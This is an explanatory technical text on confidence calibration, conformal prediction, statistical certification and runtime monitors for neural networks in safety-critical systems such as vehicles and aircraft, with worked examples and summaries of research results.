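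The coverage statement is that the set contains the correct class with probability at least 90%. Its proof assumes only that the 100 calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 images is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck.

If we knew the new image's label, we could compute its nonconformity score too and rank all 101 scores. Because no position in the order is special, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The set contains the correct class whenever the new score is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is 91 or lower. The probability of this is 91/101, or 90.1%, and ties can only increase it. Nothing in the argument depends on the network, so the guarantee also holds for an overconfident network, although a bad network produces larger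 sets.

The "+1" in step 3 matters most for small samples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for models that predict a quantity, where the nonconformity score can be the size of the error. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a runway, and its errors on eleven calibration images are 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 12 and 15 metres. For 90% coverage, the developer calculates (11 + 1) × 0.9 = 10.8, rounds up to 11 and takes the eleventh value. Every distance is then reported with a margin of plus or minus 15 metres, and the average coverage is 11/12, or 92%. Without the "+1", the developer would take the tenth value, 12 metres, and the average coverage would fall to 10/12, or 83%.

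If a system acts only when the prediction set contains a single class, conformal prediction also limits the rate of confident errors. Every confident error is a case in which the set missed the correct class, so at 90% coverage, confident errors can make up at most 10% of all inputs on average. The error rate among accepted outputs can be higher. If 500 of 1,000 images produce single-class sets and all 100 misses are among them, 20% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

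### How much depends on the calibration sample

The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration samples, but a developer has only one. If the 100 images happen to be easy, q will be too low, and every set the system later produces will be too small. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the coverage of a single predictor follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With 100 calibration images, the distribution has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. They report that around 46% of such predictors cover less than 90% of new cases, and around 10% cover less than 86%. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

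A certifier approves one particular predictor, so a guarantee about average coverage across hypothetical predictors is of little use. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose guaranteeing, at a chosen confidence level, that the particular predictor reaches a minimum coverage. The developer chooses both numbers and uses the beta distribution to find which of the sorted values to take. For a minimum coverage of 90% with 95% confidence, the developer takes the 96th smallest of the 100 values instead of the 91st. This raises the average coverage to 95% but makes the sets larger. For large samples, the two methods give nearly the same result.

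This form of guarantee is better for safety, but the rule of three applies to it too. If the developer makes the most cautious choice, the largest calibration value, coverage falls below a minimum c with probability c^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the equation from the start of this section, with c = 1 − p. A guaranteed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 calibration images. The ordinary average guarantee needs 9,999; with fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the developer has to output every class.

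### Averages, single inputs and changed conditions

Coverage is also an average over inputs. Suppose the sets miss the correct class in 8% of clear images and 48% of foggy ones. With 5% fog, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.10

and the predictor meets its target although it fails in nearly half of all foggy images. A developer can repair this by calibrating clear and foggy images separately. Each group then gets its own q and its own guarantee, but also a smaller calibration set. Of 2,000 images only 100 show fog, so the coverage in fog varies as widely as in the example above. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues met this problem in aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft and have few expensive data points for some of them.

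A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage for every individual input. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) cites a proof that, with a finite calibration set and no assumptions about the data, a method can achieve this only by including practically every answer. For example, the calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain the exact picture of the upside-down stop sign. The data therefore look the same whether the picture's correct label is "stop" or "ignore", so a method that guarantees coverage in both cases has to include both labels. The same holds for every other picture.

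Marques and Berenson settle for coverage within groups of similar situations. Their method predicts where a robot will be a moment later. It groups situations by speed, planned action and what the camera and depth sensor show, then calibrates the predictions for each group separately. The robot can then move cautiously on ground that looks icy, even on a road where nobody has collected data. In simulation, the method was about as safe as methods that need data from the test environment. The guarantee still assumes that new situations are exchangeable with the calibration data, so that data must include some driving on ice.

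Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If the operator moves the predictor above to a coast with 30% fog, its miss rate becomes 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.48, or 20%. The sets look the same as before, so the operator cannot tell from them that the miss rate has doubled. A guarantee for each group would still hold after this move, because only the proportions have changed, but it would not hold for a kind of weather that was missing from the calibration data.

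### A proposed certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning statistical testing into a formal certificate. They observe that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't quantify acceptable risk. An authority would first set a maximum failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε, such as glare or a scratched lens, that the system must withstand. The developer would then test the network against both, without needing access to its weights.

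The test starts with a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly. The developer applies many random disturbances to each image and records the highest confidence score of any wrong class after each disturbance. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the developer fits a normal curve to them and uses it to calculate how likely a disturbance is to cause an error. The certified bound is the average of this probability over all images, plus a safety margin for sampling error. The network passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

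Levy and Perl compared statistical estimates with exact probabilities on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for exact calculation. The estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For typing errors in a language model's input, the scores were often not normally distributed, but one estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%.

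That precision would be adequate for many purposes, but the worked example in the paper, an automatic emergency brake, has a δ of one in a billion per hour. The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean. For a margin t and 99% confidence, it requires

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

A margin of 1 in 10,000 requires 230 million images, and a margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10^18, which would take about 7 billion years to collect at ten images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and note that developers can calculate n in advance, but they don't calculate it themselves. The emergency-brake example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

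The units don't match either, since δ is defined per hour and the test measures errors per disturbed image. The normal curve is another weak point, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples can confirm the curve's shape only near the middle.

For overconfidence, the most serious gap is that the sample contains only images the network gets right before anyone disturbs them. A detector that confidently misses 39% of pedestrians in fog, like the one in the first section, could pass the test on the remaining 61%. The certificate therefore measures how stable the correct answers are, and a certifier would have to add the error rate on undisturbed images from a separate test.

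The bound may no longer hold when the environment changes. Levy and Perl calculate the total risk by multiplying the failure probability under each disturbance by how often the disturbance occurs, then adding the results. Suppose sensor noise is always present and causes an error with probability 0.00002, while glare occurs 1% of the time and causes an error with probability 0.003. The total is 0.00005, which is half the limit if δ is 0.0001. On a route toward the evening sun, where glare occurs 10% of the time, the same network has a total of 0.00032, more than three times the limit. The operator can calculate this from the figures in the certificate. But if nobody tested the network with snow on the lens, the sum doesn't include it, and the operator can't calculate how much risk it adds.

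Levy and Perl say that a material change in the environment immediately invalidates the certified rate, and that the certificate does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. They rely on a runtime monitor to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when conditions leave the certified range. The failure rate in service therefore also depends on how often the monitor misses such a change, which the certificate does not measure.

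## Experiments on models: how far confidence departs from accuracy

Developers can't derive a network's calibration from theory alone, so they measure it on labelled data. The results vary widely between designs. In 2017 some of the most accurate image classifiers were badly overconfident, whereas several later ones are close to calibrated, or even underconfident, on clean photographs. Calibration remains harder on distorted and unfamiliar images.

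### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 0.049. A more accurate network with 110 layers had an ECE of 0.165, and its confidence scores were well above its accuracy. Calibration also got worse when the researchers reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This fits the earlier explanation that training inflates the logits.

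Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommend, has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled images that played no part in training (5,000 for CIFAR-100) and record the logits.
3. Find the number T, called the temperature, that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on these images when all logits are divided by T.
4. In use, divide every logit by the same T before applying softmax.

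Minimizing the training loss on images set aside from training lowers the inflated scores, because the network makes errors on images it has not seen. Suppose a two-class network has a lead of 4.6 on every image, which gives a score of 0.99, but is right on only 90% of the images set aside. The loss is lowest at a score of 0.90, which requires a lead of 2.2, so T is 4.6/2.2, or about 2.1.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
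|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 20 News (news articles) | 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 |

More flexible corrections often did worse. One of them fitted about 10,000 parameters instead of a single parameter, using only 5,000 images, and raised the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 to 0.255.

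Dividing all logits by T never changes which one is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. With two classes, the ranking of images by score also stays the same. A threshold of 0.9 will stop more errors after scaling, but the developer could have stopped the same errors by raising the threshold on the unscaled scores. Temperature scaling therefore helps most when the score is used as a probability, and does little to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

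### Distorted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work when the test data differ from the training data (distribution shift). They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also tested two methods that average several outputs. An ensemble averages the scores of several networks that started training from different random weights. Dropout runs one network many times on the same image, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off.

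| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median expected calibration error (ECE) on the distorted CIFAR-10 test sets, but the ECE was still 0.18 or more on a quarter of them. The developer chooses the temperature T on clean images, so T is too small when distortion lowers accuracy faster than it lowers the confidence scores. On a dataset of online advertisements in which the researchers replaced random entries, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

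Ensembles did best overall, probably because their members tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average score. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation of a single network, although five networks achieved most of the gain. Even ensembles made many confident errors in a harder test. The researchers trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of DNA from those classes and 60 others. Among answers with a score of at least 0.9, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. That figure depends on how much of the mixture comes from unknown classes, since every answer about an unknown class is wrong.

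### Later image models

By 2021, some of the most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated on clean photographs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 classifiers from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs that don't use the convolutions of earlier image networks, ranked among the best on both measures, and their calibration worsened more slowly as distortion increased. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones.

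The amount of training data did not explain the differences. After temperature scaling, one network had an expected calibration error between 0.018 and 0.019 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture matters most, though they did not isolate which part of it.

They also found that the architectures with the best calibration on clean images tended to remain the best calibrated on other images. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images usually did not carry over, but they mostly compared correction methods on the same network, rather than different architectures. A good result on clean images is thus some evidence for an architecture, but weak evidence that a correction will still work in fog.

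*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images, and that distortion brings them close to calibration or makes them slightly overconfident. Older models go from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Underconfidence makes the system fall back more often than it needs to, which loses some useful outputs, but it also leaves a margin against overconfidence in bad conditions. Fitting temperature scaling to such a model on clean images will give a T below 1, which raises all confidence scores and uses up that margin.

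### Language models

A language model's confidence can be scored from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, or from the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the word probabilities are hard to use because the same answer can have many wordings and because training on human feedback distorts the probabilities. The two scores can also conflict, so a test of one is no evidence about the other. For example, a model told that a biased coin has a 70% chance of heads will repeat the figure correctly, but the probabilities it assigns to the words "heads" and "tails" do not match it.

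*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests the probabilities that models state when answering multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, but the benchmark is small, so this is modest evidence.

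Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can forecast its success on open-ended tasks, which is different from grading its own answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit, the model attempted 87 of them. When each solved conjecture was paired with each unsolved one, the solved one had the higher forecast in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for random forecasts. This figure measures ranking, not calibration, because halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

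Many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal. Calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. An agent that is right on 95% of its steps completes 20 steps without error 36% of the time if the errors are independent, and 95% of the time if they always occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks.

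### Counting confident errors

ECE does not count the errors that get past a confidence threshold. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, compares five methods using two measures that take the threshold into account. It plots the confident-error rate against the share of inputs on which the network is both right and confident, at thresholds 0.005 apart. The second measure shows how much useful output is lost with each reduction in errors.

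On CIFAR-10, a suitable threshold reduced the confident-error rate from almost 12% to 2%. It also reduced useful outputs to 75%, leaving 23% of images for a fallback to handle. Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off on all three datasets and had the best calibration curve on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, the plain softmax score did surprisingly well, but no threshold brought its confident-error rate as low as the other methods' lowest rates. Some of its errors presumably scored above 0.995, the highest threshold plotted.

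Learned confidence ranked second on CIFAR-10 despite being poorly calibrated. In this method, the network outputs a confidence c along with its class scores. During training, the correct answer is mixed into the class scores with weight 1 − c, so a lower c reveals more of the answer. A penalty of −log(c) grows as c falls, so the network learns to lower c mainly where it would otherwise be wrong. The trained network was very underconfident and gave many correct outputs low confidence, but it did so far more often for wrong outputs. The comparison is not quite fair because this method used a larger network than the others.

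A made-up example shows how the order can reverse. Two methods each get 900 of 1,000 images right. Method A gives every image a score of 0.9. Method B gives 850 images a score of 0.7 and gets 845 of them right. It gives the other 150 a score of 0.2 and gets 55 of them right.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.275 |
| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Confident errors | 100 | 5 |
| Useful outputs | 900 | 845 |

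Method A has the lower ECE but lets through twenty times as many errors as Method B, and no threshold helps, as with the constant score in the first section. Method B's scores are much too low, but its developer can correct them by replacing each score with the accuracy of its group, so that 0.7 becomes 0.994 and 0.2 becomes 0.367.

Calibration can also matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks from one family in a test that penalized both errors and abstentions. One network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. This more accurate network had the lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

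### Predicting whether a vehicle will stay safe

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) calibrated a score that a safety case could use more directly. Their networks use recent camera images to estimate the probability that a vehicle will be safe a set number of frames later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car that has to stay on the track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that has to stay in its lane.

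The researchers tried seven standard corrections, including temperature scaling, and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For their simplest network, predicting 180 frames ahead, this reduced the ECE on the racing car from 0.139 to 0.009. On the physical car, at 90 frames, the ECE fell from 0.280 to 0.075, which is still a large error. Some of the initial miscalibration may come from the training data, which they balanced between safe and unsafe cases regardless of the true proportions.

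A network's probabilities can be right on average, giving a low ECE, even if the images contain too little information to pick out the dangerous cases. One type of network achieved an ECE of 0.009, but when the same type was used to classify the racing car as "safe" or "unsafe" at 180 frames, it labelled 54% of the unsafe cases safe.

Some of their designs use one network to forecast the future camera image and a second, the evaluator, to classify the forecast as safe or unsafe. On ordinary racing images, the evaluator classified 0.42% of the unsafe ones as safe. On 500 hand-labelled forecasts that differed strongly from the training images, it classified 52.78% of the unsafe ones as safe. The forecasting network itself caused this difference by producing distorted images, so restricting the operational design domain (ODD) to certain tracks or weather would not have prevented it.

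Mao and colleagues reduced the 52.78% to 7.07% by letting the evaluator adapt in operation. For each image, software creates altered copies and adjusts the evaluator's weights so that its answers become consistent and confident across them. The reduction was smaller for the pole-balancing cart, from 21.51% to 16.72%. This technique complicates certification because the network in use is no longer exactly the one that passed the test. It also rewards confident answers, and Mao and colleagues did not report its effect on the ECE.

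### When experts disagree about the label

All these measurements require a correct label for each image, which developers often choose by majority vote among annotators. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) shows how this can hide overconfidence. If 70% of annotators see a cat and 30% see a dog, the image is labelled "cat". A network that gives "cat" a score of 0.99 then looks well calibrated, even though a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with it 30% of the time.

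In a small artificial example with such a 70/30 group, temperature scaling lowered the ECE against the voted labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 0.063 to 0.096. The vote treats a label that 70% of annotators chose as certain, so the loss keeps falling as the scores for that group approach 1.

The effect was also clear on real data, including the CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 51 people. Temperature scaling on voted labels reduced the ECE against individual labels only from 0.050 to 0.043. Using one randomly chosen person's label for each image instead reduced it to about 0.015, and the best temperature rose from 2.0 to about 3.2. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, where people disagree more, the same change reduced one language model's ECE from 0.106 to 0.028. A developer therefore needs only individual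 labels that haven't been merged into a vote, not 50 opinions on every image.

The value of matching a model's confidence to the spread of human opinion depends on the task. Whether one sentence implies another may be a matter of judgement, but a skin lesion is either malignant or not, and a biopsy can usually settle which. A score that matches the spread of dermatologists' opinions would still be miscalibrated if most of them were wrong. For medical images and road scenes, disagreement is a useful sign that an image is ambiguous, but it cannot replace checking the score against the facts.

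### How an ECE can mislead

Even with perfect labels, a low ECE may mean very little for an accurate component. A score cannot exceed 1, so in any group the score can exceed the accuracy by at most the group's error rate. Overconfidence alone therefore cannot raise the ECE above the overall error rate. A detector that gives every image a score of 1 and is wrong on 1 in 1,000 has an ECE of 0.001, yet no threshold on the score would stop its errors.

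The ECE also depends on how the scores are grouped. Suppose 500 outputs have a score of 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while another 500 have a score of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time. If all 1,000 fall in a single group from 0.8 to 1, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. If the group is split at 0.9, the ECE is 0.10, because score and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each half.

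Finer groups create the opposite problem when the sample is small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model produces 1,000 outputs with scores close to 0.9, sorted into 100 groups of ten. About 61 of the groups will have more or fewer than nine correct outputs. Because the ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance deviations don't cancel, and the ECE is about 0.07. With 10,000 outputs, still in 100 groups, it is about 0.024. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.99, it is only 0.018 even with 1,000 outputs, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated although both are perfectly calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found this effect in real networks. The more accurate members of one family looked either better or worse calibrated than the others, depending on the number of groups.

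An applicant can also lower the ECE by adding easy images to the test set. If a network has an ECE of 0.09 on 1,000 difficult images, adding 9,000 on which it is almost perfectly calibrated lowers the overall ECE to about 0.009, but the network still makes the same confident errors on the difficult images. The fog example in the first section shows the same dependence on the mix of test data.

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, object that the ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Keeping the sign does not fully solve this, since positive and negative gaps can cancel out. For two classes, they propose averaging the following quantity, where p is the score for the first class and x is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise:

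(p − x) × log(p / (1 − p))

The measure is +0.41 for a model with scores of 0.99 and an accuracy of 90%, and −0.20 for one with scores of 0.90 and an accuracy of 99%, although both have an ECE of 0.09. But it can't distinguish a model that always outputs 0.5 from a perfect one, because it is zero for both.

### What laboratory datasets leave out

On CIFAR and ImageNet, models classify pictures. A vehicle's detector must also find the objects, and when it misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no output and so no score to calibrate. An ECE computed over a detector's outputs leaves out these misses, which can be the most dangerous errors.

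The distorted test sets show that calibration can fail, but not how often it will fail in a given ODD. Ovadia and colleagues gave each of their 80 distortions the same weight. On a real route, fog may be common, some of the other distortions may never occur, and rain, dusk and a dirty lens may occur together. The median of 0.032 for ensembles on ImageNet therefore does not estimate the corresponding value for any road. Separate photographs also cannot show how long an error lasts, which matters because a detector that is confidently wrong for one frame poses a different risk from one that is confidently wrong for three seconds.

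Recordings from the ODD itself would address much of this, but they contain few of the events that matter most. Mao and colleagues say they used simulators and a small test car instead of an existing road dataset partly because safety violations are rare in that dataset.

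## Tests of runtime monitors and fallbacks

Testing misses some confident errors, so many engineers add a runtime monitor that can hand control to a person or a simpler program. How much this strengthens a safety case depends on the share of errors the monitor catches and on what the fallback can still do when it takes over.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the design in ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. It has four parts:

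1. A complex function, such as a neural network, controls the vehicle. Nobody has shown that it is safe by itself.
2. A safety monitor compares the vehicle's state with limits that engineers set beforehand.
3. A switch disconnects the complex function when the vehicle crosses a limit.
4. A recovery function, simple enough to verify by conventional means, brings the vehicle to a safe state.

One experimental system uses a runtime monitor on an aircraft that taxis by following the runway's centreline. A network finds the line in camera images. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the line, or if the network's result differs greatly from that of a conventional vision program. A third check is meant to detect images unlike the training images, but its designers did not trust it enough to let safety depend on it.

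The report by Cima and colleagues comes from a project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, completed in 2021. They rated the possible failures of a camera system that detects other aircraft, on aviation's scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic:

| Loss of traffic detection | System advises a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
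|---|---|---|
| With a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| With a warning, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| No warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| No warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Detection is lost in all four rows, but a warning lowers the severity by one or two steps. A confident error is a failure without a warning, so a monitor that catches it adds the warning and moves the error to a less severe row. The ratings for the advisory system assume that pilots watch for traffic as carefully as they would without the system.

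### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check whether height, speed and position are within the operational design domain (ODD). These values come from other sensors, so an overconfident network cannot distort them. But a network can also fail inside its ODD, as the upside-down stop sign in the first section showed.

Other monitors measure image quality, such as brightness or contrast. Cima and colleagues warn against relying on automatic correction, because software can brighten a dark image until its average brightness looks normal, but the image may still lack details that a well-lit one would contain. They also recommend measuring each part of the image separately, because glare from the sun can affect only the corner where another aircraft is flying.

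A third approach measures how similar an input is to the development data. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests, so software first compresses it to a few numbers. If the compressed values are unusual, so is the image, but an unusual image can also have ordinary compressed values, because compression discards details that may matter. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, also points to a problem of definition. A training set might contain sunshine at two airports but fog at only one of them. It is unclear whether a monitor should reject fog at the other airport, especially if the network handles it well.

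Engineers can also run several models and raise an alarm when the models disagree, but this misses any error they all share. In one of Daedalean's tests, a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. It had been trained on pictures of a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A check of height or brightness would not flag a cone on a clear day, and a second network trained on the same pictures might make the same mistake.

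### A flight test with mannequins

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an ODD monitor at the German Aerospace Center. In the scenario, an air taxi must not land while people are on the landing pad. A small drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people, and a neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for the mannequins.

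The operational design domain allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and certain areas of the airfield. A second monitor measured the brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges in each image. A safety switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if both monitors found no problem.

The drone made twelve flights, six of which broke the limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand and compared the results:

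| Images | Share of detections that were correct (precision) | Share of people detected (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, but the size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the researchers chose to make. An aircraft that always stayed within the limits would see no improvement. The recall of 0.87 matters more to a certifier, because it means that the network still missed 13% of the mannequins in conditions that the ODD monitor approves. A hovering aircraft can take many images before it lands, but a person who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next, so the misses are not independent. If they were, two images would reduce the figure to 1.7%.

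For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights. Any threshold between those values would have separated the taped images from the others perfectly. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one severe kind of blur, and a thin film of moisture might give values in between. The monitors were also not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether the aircraft would abandon a landing in time.

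### Finding the conditions to exclude

Torens and colleagues set their limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to base such decisions on measured performance. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate estimate for each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the network runs in a vehicle without influencing it. With a neutral starting assumption, the formulas are:

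estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

They applied this to a network that detects people in a large collection of driving images:

| Situation | People detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
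| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 0.653 hides the poor result in fog and looks extremely certain. With only 22 people in the sample, the true recall in fog at dawn or dusk could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, and the range is wider if several of them appeared in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data. Even 44% is far below the daytime figure, so there is already a good case for excluding these conditions until more data arrive.

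The neutral starting assumption is less suitable for a safety case when data are very scarce. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The formula still gives an estimated recall of (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%. Herd and colleagues see this as an advantage over a recall of 0% based on one truck, and the high uncertainty of 0.67 does show that more tests are needed. But a certifier who reads only the estimate would credit the network with a success rate that no observation supports. The method also accepts a pessimistic starting assumption of 10%, which would lower the estimate to 7%.

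### Withholding suspect outputs

A monitor can assess individual outputs rather than the conditions, and withhold any that seem unreliable. This is called abstention. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compared several ways to abstain. One checks the input before classification, another applies a threshold to the confidence score afterwards, and a "safety wrapper" withholds the output if either check fails.

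They trained classifiers to distinguish normal operation from cyberattacks or equipment faults. Some attack and fault types appeared only in the test data, to imitate unforeseen events. The table shows part of their results. All percentages except those in the last column are shares of all inputs, so "errors after" is the confident-error rate.

| Task and classifier | Check | Errors before | Errors after | Outputs withheld | Withheld outputs that were wrong |
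|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, logistic regression | Score below 0.8 | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, boosted decision trees | Score below 0.8 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.02% | 57% |
| Cyberattacks, boosted decision trees | Safety wrapper | 12.3% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 31% |
| Equipment faults, boosted decision trees | Score below 0.8 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Equipment faults, boosted decision trees | Input check | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |

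The same threshold of 0.8 withheld 62% of one classifier's outputs and almost none of another's. In the equipment test, about 12% of the data came from an oil leak, a fault missing from the training data, and the classifier's error rate was also about 12%. It probably classified nearly every oil leak as normal operation, with a score above 0.8. When Zoppi and colleagues raised the threshold until the classifier withheld 12.8% of its outputs, the error rate fell only to 11.4%, because most of the withheld outputs were correct.

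The input check caught almost all of these errors and withheld few other outputs. It used a decision tree, which must be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and the paper does not explain where the unfamiliar examples came from. If they resembled the oil leaks in the test, the result is little evidence of how the check would handle unforeseen faults.

On one set of small photographs, a safety wrapper withheld more than half of an image classifier's outputs. This reduced errors from 40.8% to 13.9% of all images, but it also reduced usable correct answers from 59.2% to 33.7%.

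### DEM and the cost of false alarms

In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose certifying individual outputs instead of the whole network. For each image, their software creates random copies with slightly altered pixels and counts how many the network puts in the same class as the original. It certifies the output if the count is above a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a human expert. The developers choose a threshold and a size of alteration for each class, using 1,000 copies of each test image.

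The method targets adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly to make the network fail. Such errors are often unstable, so many of the altered copies land in a different class. Katz and colleagues tested it on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. For one of them, the best and worst classes for correct outputs were:

| Class | Attacks flagged | Correct outputs certified |
|---|---|---|
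| Frog | 99% | 99% |
| Cat | 91% | 51% |

An older detection method flagged only 43% to 57% of the attacks on this network, depending on the class. Katz and colleagues consider DEM's results good enough for aerospace in some classes but not overall. Even the best class falls far short of aviation's one-in-a-billion target. The test included 452 attacks in the frog class, and by the rule of three, detecting all of them would only have shown a miss rate below about 1 in 150.

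The researchers also removed every image that the network misclassified without an attack, which is a larger gap where overconfidence is concerned. Levy and Perl's certificate has the same weakness. If a network mistakes a pedestrian in fog for a post, and makes the same mistake on nearly all the altered copies, DEM will certify the error.

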